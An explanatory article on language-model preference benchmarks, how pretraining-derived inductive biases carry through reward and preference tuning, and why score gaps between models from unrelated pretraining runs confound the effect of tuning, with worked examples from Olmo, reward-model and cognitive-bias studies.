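# Comparing Language Models on Preference Benchmarks: Confounding from Different Inductive Biases and the Case for Same-Lineage Pairs

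## Preference benchmarks and how related models are made

A preference benchmark scores a language model by its agreement with human preferences. Some collect votes between two models' answers. Others test whether a model can identify the answer already labeled as better in a pair, or measure how well it predicts choices people have made. Developers cite the scores to persuade people to use their models. Researchers use them to check whether preference tuning, the training step meant to move a model towards what people like, has worked.

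This second use is confounded when the two models come from separate training runs, because they differ in nearly everything else as well as their preference tuning. Those differences include their inductive biases (whatever makes a learner favour one generalisation over another that fits the same data equally well). Which comparisons avoid this confounding depends on how developers make a model and what they save during training.

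### From base model to assistant

Developers train a chat assistant in stages, and each stage starts with the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from the stage before. The first stage, pretraining, uses trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next token better. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because lists of questions also occur on the web.

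Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a convenient example because Ai2 released the data and the saved models from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" weighted towards maths, code and question answering, then a shorter run on long documents. These three stages took about 47 days for the larger of the two Olmo 3 models, and everything afterwards took about nine. The team deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in midtraining, so even a base model has usually been trained on some text that resembles an assistant's output.

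Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next token, but on prompts paired with example answers, which the model learns to imitate. Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for ordinary chat, used about 2.15 million prompts at this stage.

Preference tuning works from comparisons. Each training record holds a prompt and two answers, with a mark against the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on these records, so that it gives the better answer of each pair a higher score. They then have the language model write answers of its own, score those with the reward model, and adjust the weights towards answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Zhang and Ranganath (2025),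 in *Preference learning made easy*, give the quantity at its centre, the probability that the model in training assigns to the correct label:

$$\sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the better answer and y⁻ the worse one. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, and β is a constant. The model in training is p_θ, while p_ref is a frozen reference, normally a copy of the model that training started from. In that case, the two are identical at the first step, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives 0.5 for every pair. DPO training then raises this probability by changing p_θ relative to that particular starting model.

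The judgements need not come from people. For many of the roughly 260,000 prompts in Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data, Ettinger and colleagues treated the answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, as the better one and the answer from a very small model, Qwen3 0.6B, as the worse one, without anyone reading either. For others, a GPT model chose the better answer. They then trained the model further with reinforcement learning on a mixture of chat, maths and code, where much of the reward came from automatic checks, such as whether a maths answer was right.

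A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one stage of this process, and a lineage is a chain of checkpoints, each the starting point for the next. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) documents a rerun of the later stages of OLMo 2 1B, an older and smaller Ai2 model. According to its settings, midtraining starts from the pretrained model at step 1,907,359, SFT from the end of midtraining, DPO from the final SFT model, and reinforcement learning from the final DPO model. The run also saves a checkpoint every 1,000 updates during SFT and every 500 during DPO, so a lineage can contain far more checkpoints than the few a developer names and publishes.

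### Families and lineages

Product names don't show whether models share a pretraining run. A model family is a set of models that one developer releases under one name. Models of different sizes in a family usually come from separate runs, though a developer can also make a small model by removing parts of a larger one. Olmo 3, for example, comes with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (weights), and Ai2 pretrained the two sizes separately on the same mix of data. The smaller model trained with a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and batches of 4 million tokens. The larger used 6 × 10⁻⁴ and 8 million, and its run stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens instead of 5.93 trillion. Neither model's weights derive from the other's, so for the purpose of a comparison they are unrelated models, meaning models that share no pretraining run.

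Models in a single lineage can also come from different organizations. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the checkpoints behind Zephyr-7B-β, a Hugging Face chat model. Mistral AI pretrained the first, Mistral-7B-v0.1, and an SFT checkpoint comes between it and Zephyr. Similarly, Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade-8B starts from one of Alibaba's Qwen3 base models, and Ai2's Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1.

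Research papers use the word "family" in different ways. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies seven chains of three checkpoints each, including the Zephyr, Nemotron and Tülu chains, and uses "family" and "lineage" as synonyms. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) sorts 120 pairs of models into 23 families labeled with brand names such as Qwen, Gemma and Llama. Readers have to look up the checkpoints to find out whether two models share a pretraining run.

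Lineages can also branch. Ai2 trained an SFT model that writes out its reasoning, as a step towards Olmo 3 Think, and then started the SFT stage of Olmo 3 Instruct from that same model because this raised the average benchmark score of a trial version by 3.3 points. Olmo 3 Instruct therefore went through two rounds of SFT after Olmo 3 Base, as well as DPO and reinforcement learning. Some lineages have no public base model. Ettinger and colleagues point out that this is true of Qwen3 32B, one of Olmo's closest competitors. Nobody outside Alibaba can therefore compare Qwen3 32B with its base model.

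### Votes between two answers

The best-known preference benchmark is Arena, a public website that opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena (LMArena, *Leaderboard Policy*, 2025) and later became LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names are revealed count towards the rankings.

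The simplest score from such votes is a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. Zhang and Ranganath define it exactly, as an average over prompts x, the model's answers y and an opponent's answers y₀:

$$\text{Win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{model}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \text{opponent}}\big[P(y \text{ preferred to } y_0 \mid x)\big]$$

They also prove that any score consistent with both people's preferences and how often a model writes each answer must take this form, except that an increasing function may be applied to the probability inside the brackets. By this definition, changing the prompts, the opponent or the voters will change a model's win rate even if the model stays the same.

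Raw win rates are awkward when models have met different opponents. Arena therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every language model a single number, its strength s, and sets

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. The strength gaps are then ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. They add up to 1.253, and σ(1.253) is about 0.778, so the model predicts that A will beat C in 78% of votes, even if no one has compared the two directly. The model assumes that preferences depend only on these gaps, so adding the same constant to every strength changes nothing. This is a strong assumption, because real preferences can form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of strengths can reproduce.

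Arena rescales the strengths so that good models score above a thousand, and publishes an interval with each score. The worked example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the ranking code, uses votes released in July 2025. In it, OpenAI's o3 has a rating of 1079 and a version of ChatGPT-4o has 1078, each with a margin of about seven points either way. The table lists o3 higher, but a one-point difference is too small, given those margins, to show which model voters prefer.

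The procedure has grown more elaborate since then. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it is ranked, and at least a fifth of battles to be between two publicly available models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes filters that thin out very common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and drop conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its name. Battles between models that appear often get less weight. Since May 2026 Arena has also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats that it turns into a battle partway through. It found that these votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier turns, so it added a term to the Bradley–Terry fit to correct for each bias. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, is not strictly a preference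 benchmark, because it scores models on signals such as file downloads and retries as well as votes.

Arena's voters are self-selected, whereas Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, uses a chosen sample from the UK and the US for its HUMAINE benchmark. Each participant talks to two anonymous models about a subject of their own and compares them on task performance, communication style, fluidity and trust, and then overall. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 51 models and 50,769 decisive votes up to June 2026. The choice of sample affects the rankings, as DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher among American participants than among British ones. Single votes are also hard to predict. Prolific's best predictor, built from the conversations, picked the winner about 66% of the time, and three further attempts to improve on it failed. Prolific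 leaves open whether the remaining variation is noise or a signal it has not found. Either way, a preference score is meaningful only as an average over a large number of votes.

Collecting human votes costs money, so many benchmarks instead use a judge model, a language model that decides which answer is better. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu et al., 2025) breaks such a system into a set of prompts, a judge, a type of comparison and a method of combining the verdicts. In AlpacaEval 2, a common example, the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model, and the benchmark reports a win rate corrected for answer length. A judge model can be biased towards some models' answers.

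### Pairs with a label

A second design needs no new votes at all. The benchmark is a fixed list of prompts, each with one answer labelled as preferred and one as rejected, and the question is whether a model's own scoring puts them in the same order. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, defines the resulting agreement rate as

$$A_M(P_{\text{pair}}) = \mathbb{P}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim P_{\text{pair}}}\big[S_M(x, y^+) > S_M(x, y^-)\big]$$

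The agreement rate A is the probability that model M's score S_M is higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one, when a prompt and its two answers are drawn at random from the population of pairs, P_pair. A finite benchmark only estimates this rate. If a model orders 720 of 1,000 independent pairs correctly, the estimate is 0.72, and a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the true rate between 0.677 and 0.763 with at least 95% confidence. Li also uses a centred version, 2A − 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. In this example it is 0.44.

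The score S_M can be any measure that assigns a number to an answer. For a reward model, it is the reward. For an ordinary language model, Li uses the average log-probability per token, which measures how readily the model would have written that answer. This makes the method usable on base models, which are unsuited to Arena's voting. Li ran four sizes of Qwen2.5, in base and instruction-tuned versions, on 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a public collection for testing reward models. The tuned version scored higher at every size, from 0.6250 against 0.6148 for the smallest (a difference within the margin of error) to 0.7705 against 0.7262 for the largest. Size mattered as much as tuning, as the untuned 7B model, at 0.7262, slightly beat the tuned 3B model, at 0.7232.

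Such a score depends on which pairs are in the list. In Li's runs, agreement was high on code and much lower on safety and refusals. The score is also little guide to what the model writes when it generates its own answers. The listed answers may be ones the model would almost never produce, and Zhang and Ranganath cite evidence that ranking accuracy correlates only weakly with win rate. A likely answer is also not always a good one, because common phrasing and length affect an answer's probability whether or not they make it more useful.

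### Recorded human choices

In the remaining design, a model predicts how people responded. *SimBench* (2025) combines 20 datasets of human responses and compares the distribution of answers a model predicts with the distribution people gave. A perfect match scores 100, and assigning equal probability to every option scores 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models tested, at 40.80. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below 0.

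Shapira and colleagues score how well models predict 10,050 individual decisions people made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that shrinks with each round, and the other player accepts or rejects each proposal. The researchers give the model the rules and the dialogue so far, then record the probability it assigns to each possible decision as the next word. They divide the probability of "accept" by the total probability of all the allowed decisions. The model's score for a game is the correlation between this result and what people did, across all decisions in the game. The researchers exclude a pair of models from a game if either model puts less than 80% of its probability on the allowed words, because the division would then magnify small and unreliable numbers.

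Votes measure approval, but a recorded choice may be one that nobody would recommend, such as turning down a decent offer in order to punish the other player for an earlier one. Preference tuning trains on approval, so it could raise a model's win rate while making its predictions of behaviour worse. Shapira and colleagues designed their study to test for this.

### Two questions

People use preference benchmark scores to answer two questions. One is which model people prefer, which matters to a company choosing a chatbot. The other is whether preference tuning brought a model closer to human preferences. The AlpacaEval 2 results that Ettinger and colleagues report for small models can be used for both. Qwen3 8B scores 49.8 and the final Olmo 3 7B Instruct scores 40.9, so Qwen's answers are more popular on this test, which uses a judge model in place of people. That result holds regardless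 of how either model came to produce its answers.

For the other question, whether Ai2's preference tuning worked, the relevant figures are Olmo's own scores of 21.8 after SFT and 43.3 after DPO, with only the DPO stage in between. The gap between Olmo's 43.3 and Qwen2.5 7B's 23.0 is almost as large, but it is poor evidence about the tuning because the two models share no pretraining run.

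## Inductive bias and what a pretrained model passes on

Models from separate pretraining runs can learn different things from the same preference data, partly because they have different inductive biases.

### What the term means

In 1980 Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", other than strict agreement with the training examples. Gordon and desJardins quote this definition in a 1995 survey but use the word more broadly. Neither sense is a criticism, because training examples never determine what to do in every new case, and a learner with no bias could only repeat what it had already seen.

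Suppose the better answer in every pair of a preference dataset is both more accurate and longer. The rules "choose the accurate answer" and "choose the long answer" then fit every pair equally well. One learner may pick up the first rule and another the second, and they will disagree when comparing a short, accurate answer with a long, wrong one. This disagreement can't come from a difference in their data, because both learners saw the same pairs.

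Early learning programs started from scratch, so their bias came from their design. Preference tuning starts from a model already trained on trillions of tokens, and what the model learned from them affects which rule it learns from the preference data. The pretrained model therefore acts as a prior, which in statistics means the probabilities assigned before seeing the data. A prior matters most when the data are few or are consistent with many rules, and preference datasets are small compared with pretraining datasets.

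Inductive bias is different from capability, which is how well a model can do a task. Two models can solve the same share of maths problems and still answer differently when a question has no right answer. Inductive bias is also different from prejudice against a social group, the everyday meaning of "bias". It can lead to prejudice if a model generalises from stereotyped text, but it can also lead to a habit of writing in bullet points.

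Judge bias is a separate kind of bias, a tilt in how a judge model scores other models' answers. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) measures such tilts by estimating how much one feature of an answer changes its chance of winning when the other features stay the same. The effect of directly fulfilling a sensitive request instead of refusing it was about four percentage points lower when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge than when people were. Other models came closer to the human figure. The tilt was measured in the finished model, so it could come from pretraining, Anthropic's later training, or both.

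### Where it comes from

Several parts of pretraining contribute to a model's inductive bias. The architecture, or layout of the network, makes some patterns easier to represent than others. The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the weights, and networks trained with the usual one, stochastic gradient descent, tend to learn simple patterns first.

Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, also vary between families. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's Gemma models with Meta's Llama models on a list of 162 nouns related to human values. Only 82 of the nouns were single lower-case tokens in both vocabularies. Each of the other 80 takes more than one token in at least one family.

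Developers also collect different pretraining text, filter it differently and mix it in different proportions. Christian and colleagues suggest that leaving out some perspectives, or including too much of others, creates imbalances that persist through later training.

It is hard to say how much each of these factors contributes. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, list the make-up of the data, its wording, tokenization, filtering and sampling as likely causes of the differences they found between models, but they did not test any of them. A direct test would require pretraining the same model several times, changing one factor each time, which they rule out as too expensive. Most studies compare whole pretrained models and so do not separate the effects of these factors.

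### Why reward tuning keeps the base model's leanings

For RLHF, the mathematics gives the base model's influence an exact form. The training looks for a model π that earns a high reward r without moving far from the base model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The second term is the penalty for drifting. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of log(π/π_base) over the answers that the new model writes. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they separate. A large β means a weak penalty. (The β in the DPO formula earlier is the reciprocal of this one, so there a large value means a strong penalty.) The solution is

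$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big)$$

where Z_x is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, put both terms of the objective under one average. Together they equal

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log Z_x - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r\big)\Big)$$

Z_x does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π_r, which makes the divergence zero.

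The solution has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model's probability as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the likelihood. Tuning therefore reweights the base model's probabilities rather than replacing them.

Suppose two base models can each answer a prompt with A or B. The first gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, while the second gives A 0.2 and B 0.8. Both are then tuned with the same reward, which doubles the weight of B and leaves the weight of A unchanged.

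| | B before tuning | Weights of A and B after the reward | B after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.33 |
| Model 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 and 1.6 | 1.6 / 1.8 = 0.89 |

The reward has doubled the odds of B against A in both models. Yet the first still gives A twice as often as B, while the second gives B eight times as often as A. Anyone who compared only the finished models might credit the second with better preference tuning, which is the confounding that matters for benchmark scores.

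The first model would catch up, reaching 0.89, if the reward multiplied the odds of B by 32 instead of 2. Cutting the penalty to a fifth of its strength would achieve this, since 2⁵ = 32, but the same change would raise the second model's probability of B to 0.99. If the base model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, no reward can increase it.

Real training only approximates this solution, because developers stop after a limited number of steps and the model learns from a sample of answers. The example also assumes that both models are trained on the same reward, but in practice the reward may come from models that have their own biases.

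### Reward models built on different base models

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it has a pretraining history too. Christian and colleagues set out to measure what reward models inherit from that pretraining.

The researchers tested ten of the leading reward models on RewardBench, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. They used 54 prompts that ask for a single word. Half ask for the best thing there is, in wordings such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half ask for the worst. Each reward model scored the words on a fixed list as possible answers, and the researchers ranked the words by score. The list comes from psychology and groups words under agency, which covers individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which covers relationships (love, family, friendship).

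On the "best thing" prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the "worst thing" prompts, whereas a reward model that simply gave high scores to certain words would have ranked them high on both sets of prompts.

The averages were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d), which the researchers describe as a medium effect. If both sets of rankings followed a bell curve, a random draw from the higher set would exceed one from the lower set a little over 60% of the time, so the two sets overlap a lot. The contrast is sharper at the top of the rankings. Of the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words, but the gap was smaller,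 at 3.67 to 2.33.

A second word list, covering five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. On the "best thing" prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the words about care showed the expected reversal on the "worst thing" prompts.

These ten reward models differ in more than their base models. Three of the four Gemma-based ones have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion, and several developers built them with different methods. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found a better-controlled case, in which one developer used the same preference data to train a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based one to "Freedom".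 Because a single pair is weak evidence, the team then examined the language models on which the reward models were built.

The study ranked the 82 shared nouns by the probability that a small model from each family, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gives each noun as an answer. The split between agency and communion appeared again, with the same reversal on the "worst thing" prompts. It appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the pretrained versions, which had not been trained to act as assistants. This is the study's strongest evidence that the difference begins in pretraining.

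The researchers then compared the instruction-tuned versions across sizes, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters for Llama 3 and from 2 billion to 27 billion for Gemma 2. They treated the difference between two models' log-probabilities as a reward, with extra weight on tokens that at least one of the two would plausibly write. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" for Llama relative to Gemma in all 21 comparisons. The gap grew with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, with the size of the Llama model, so larger models evidently don't converge on the same answer.

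### Training on identical data

For the most direct test, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models that differed only in the starting model. They started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct and used the same preference pairs, learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data for both. The pairs came from two datasets that do not overlap. Skywork has about 77,000 pairs, and Unified Feedback has about 850,000, from which they drew samples of 13,000 to 106,000. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps to track how the models' leanings changed.

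In the Skywork run, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. The words whose scores changed most show that the data moved the models towards a middle position from opposite sides, though neither reached it. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "teachers". The Llama-based model's scores rose for "marriages" and "families" and fell for "accuracy".

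Changing the dataset made little difference, but adding more data helped. The researchers estimate that offsetting the difference between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 preference pairs or more. A large developer could obtain that many, so on this evidence alone, the inherited bias might be a problem only for small projects.

Two further results make that less likely. First, the team repeated the runs with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the resulting reward model favoured communion words even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap to the Llama-based model did not narrow during the Skywork run and may have widened. After 100,000 pairs, it still differed from both of the other models. Second, reward models that another team built on Gemma and Llama with more than 630,000 pairs also showed a large gap. However, that team's method deliberately preserves the starting model's ability to generate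 text, which may preserve its leanings as well.

The controlled runs also have limits. They start from instruction-tuned models, which Meta, Google and Alibaba had already trained to act as assistants, so they isolate the combined effect of everything before reward training. Only the probabilities from the pretrained versions link the Llama–Gemma difference to pretraining itself. The models are small and the answers are one word long, although the earlier study found similar patterns in longer answers. The team also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. This could make a starting model's traits more durable than if all the weights could change.

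A language model trained with RLHF can inherit biases in two ways. The KL penalty keeps it close to its own base model, and the reward model adds biases inherited from its own base model. If both base models come from the same family, these biases may push the language model in the same direction. Christian and colleagues measured reward scores but did not tune language models with them, so the size of this combined effect is still unknown.

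### Starting model, feedback data and method

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, tracked language models through preference tuning. They ran all eight combinations of two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two feedback datasets and two training methods. UltraFeedback consists of AI-written judgements that emphasise following instructions and telling the truth, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF consists of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. The training methods were DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF.

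Their test is about politeness. In one story, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The model learns the expert's real opinion, from one to five stars, and picks what the expert would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The researchers then fit a formula from cognitive science, in which a speaker chooses a remark u with probability

$$P(u) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha\,\big[\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}\big]\Big)$$

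The three U terms measure how well a remark conveys the true opinion, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it presents the speaker as having a particular balance of honesty and kindness. The fitted weights ω show how much each goal counts in the model's choices, and α shows how consistently it picks the best remark.

Across both datasets and both methods, Qwen gave more weight to conveying the truth than Llama did, and less to presentation. The feedback data also shifted the weights in the expected direction. UltraFeedback raised the weight on information in both models, while HH-RLHF raised the weight on the listener's feelings. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. After that, the gap between the two models remained, much as it had between the reward models in the Skywork run. Murthy and colleagues cautiously conclude that the starting model may matter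 more than either the data or the method.

One of their measures, the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project, doesn't fit this conclusion. It runs from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all honesty). PPO brought all four of its runs to about 0.7, whichever model they started from, while DPO left Qwen close to 1 and Llama noticeably lower. On this measure, then, whether the difference between the models survived depended on the training method.

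Murthy and colleagues call Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct base models, but both had already been through their developers' assistant training. Some of what looks like a persistent effect of pretraining could instead come from that earlier tuning.

A model family also does not have one fixed character. The Qwen-based reward model stood out for favouring words about relationships, but in the cake stories Qwen generally gave less weight to the listener's feelings than Llama did. The tests and model sizes differ, so a label such as "warm" or "blunt" for a whole family would not hold across benchmarks.

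Itzhak and colleagues avoid the problem of earlier tuning by starting from models that had only been pretrained, OLMo-7B and Google's older T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model separately on two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, repeating every combination with three random seeds. They then tested the fine-tuned models for 32 cognitive biases, which are errors of judgement familiar from human psychology, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number in the question shifts the answer.

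Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1, and is high when the members of a group are close to each other and far from other groups. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. Even 0.104 is low, so the groups overlap considerably. Chance also affects the patterns of bias. When the team repeated the original fine-tuning, the results, averaged over three seeds, correlated with the published models' scores at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

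The study's results on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, come close to Mitchell's original definition of inductive bias. On valid arguments, both pretrained models scored near zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most of the OLMo-based models stayed negative and most of the T5-based ones stayed positive. The same data affected the two models in opposite ways, which their scores before tuning would not have predicted. An inductive bias can therefore exist without showing in a base model's own answers, which the simple A and B example does not capture.

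These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, not preference tuning, and T5 differs from OLMo in architecture and size as well as in data. They also used LoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed. But the team found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned without LoRA, so the fixed weights are less likely to explain the result.

### Evidence that families are alike

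Other findings make the choice of family look less important. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studied which qualities of an answer, such as correctness or clarity, drive the choices of 32 language models. Models of similar size tended to have similar preferences, regardless of how developers had trained them. Similarly, size mattered as much as tuning in the Qwen2.5 results on RewardBench.

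The models in that study are about three years old, but its finding need not conflict with the newer ones. Training on any large collection of text pushes a model to rank correct answers above wrong ones, and larger models are better at telling the two apart. Model families can rank correct answers alike and still differ on whether freedom or love is the greatest thing ever. Li, Zhou and colleagues also found that alignment training did little to change the preferences of pretrained models, which fits the view that a model's preferences come mostly from pretraining.

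Commercial models from different families also respond to instructions in similar ways. Murthy and colleagues gave the cake stories to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and told them to be informative, to be kind or to balance the two. All three families shifted in the same directions, and by more than people do when given the same goals. These results do not show that the families start with the same tendencies, or that further training would affect each in the same way.

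Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, seem at first to offer more direct evidence. Their method weights the questions in ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of maths and knowledge, so that the total score ranks models in the order a reward model would. In one experiment they learned the weights from 64 models of one family at a time (Qwen2, Llama, Mistral, Gemma or Phi), then used them to rank larger Llama or Qwen models. The family being ranked was the best one to learn from in 11 of 24 cases, and they conclude that choosing by family is not very different from choosing at random.

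That conclusion is doubtful given the paper's own numbers. A random choice among five families would match in about 5 of the 24 cases, less than half of the 11 matches the paper found. But some families were better to learn from whatever the target, and Qwen2 was the best in 10 of the 24 cases. A fairer baseline accounts for this by shuffling the winners between the two targets, which gives about 8 matches on average. Eleven is somewhat more than that, but the cases overlap, so they can't support a firm conclusion either way. For example, the group of models above 13 billion parameters includes those above 30 and 70 billion.

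The experiment also has little bearing on what families prefer. Gutierrez and colleagues tested whether the link between benchmark questions and a reward model's ranking carries over from one family to another. That link could carry over perfectly even if the two families give quite different answers to the same prompt.

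## Why a score gap between unrelated models has no single cause

Base models have different leanings, so two unrelated models would usually get different scores on a preference benchmark even without preference tuning. A gap between their final scores combines this starting difference with the effects of tuning on each model. The final scores alone aren't enough to separate the two, a problem statisticians call confounding.

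### The score without tuning

Epidemiologists needed a precise definition of confounding because they often compare people who differ in many ways. Greenland and Robins (2009), in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, review the definition they first published in 1986. Each person has two potential outcomes, one with a treatment and one without it, and the effect of the treatment is the difference between them. Only one of these outcomes happens, and the missing one is called the counterfactual. Researchers therefore use the outcomes of untreated people to estimate what would have happened to the treated people without treatment. If the two groups would have fared differently even without treatment, the estimate mixes that difference with the effect of the treatment, which is called confounding.

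For a preference-tuned model, the counterfactual is the score that the same model would have had without preference tuning. Take two invented families, P and Q, each with a single lineage:

| | Before preference tuning | After preference tuning | Effect of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| Q | 58 | 60 | +2 |

Suppose a researcher wants to know what tuning did for P, but has only the tuned P and the untuned Q. The scores are 55 and 58, so tuning appears to have cost three points. Writing S₁ for a score after tuning and S₀ for a score before it, the comparison splits into two parts:

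$$\underbrace{S_1(P)-S_0(Q)}_{-3} \;=\; \underbrace{S_1(P)-S_0(P)}_{+15} \;+\; \underbrace{S_0(P)-S_0(Q)}_{-18}$$

The researcher wanted to measure the +15 effect, but the starting gap of −18 between the two families outweighs it and makes a helpful treatment look harmful.

People more often compare two finished models. Q then leads P by 60 to 55, although tuning raised P's score by 13 points more than Q's. P started 18 points behind, so it still finished five behind. Nobody could work this out from the final scores alone. If P had started at 54 and Q at 45, the final scores would be the same, but tuning would have added one point to P and 15 to Q.

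All four scores together still don't show that P's developer has the better tuning recipe, because the same recipe can improve one base model more than another.

The comparison with untuned Q gives the wrong effect only because the two models' untuned scores differ. If Q had also scored 40 without tuning, the researcher would have found the correct effect of 15, even if tuning would not have changed Q's score. Greenland and Robins call groups like these "partially exchangeable", meaning that they would have the same outcome under one condition but not necessarily under the other.

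### Common causes, imbalance and noise

In the strict case of confounding, something influences both the treatment and the outcome. A developer's budget could do this, since a rich developer can pay for more pretraining and more preference data. Suppose base models from rich developers score 60, those from poor developers score 40, and only the rich developers tune heavily. Even if heavy tuning has no effect, heavily tuned models will score 20 points higher than the rest. Adding a thousand more models from the same developers will make that gap look more certain without removing the confounding.

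Imbalance between two models can distort a comparison even without a common cause. For example, a coin toss could decide which of P and Q gets preference tuning. If P gets it, the comparison is 55 against 58, a difference of −3. If Q gets it, the comparison is 60 against 40, a difference of +20. The true effects are 15 for P and 2 for Q, so both comparisons are badly wrong. The two differences average 8.5, the same as the true effects, but the researcher gets only one toss and so sees only one of them.

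Greenland and Robins make the same point about medical trials. If two groups differ in age and sex, their death rates will almost certainly differ for reasons other than the treatment, even when researchers assigned the treatment at random. In a large randomised trial these imbalances tend to be small, and the confidence interval allows for what remains. A comparison of two unrelated language models has only one model on each side, and the models differ in size, pretraining data, tokenizer and tuning all at once, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effects of these differences.

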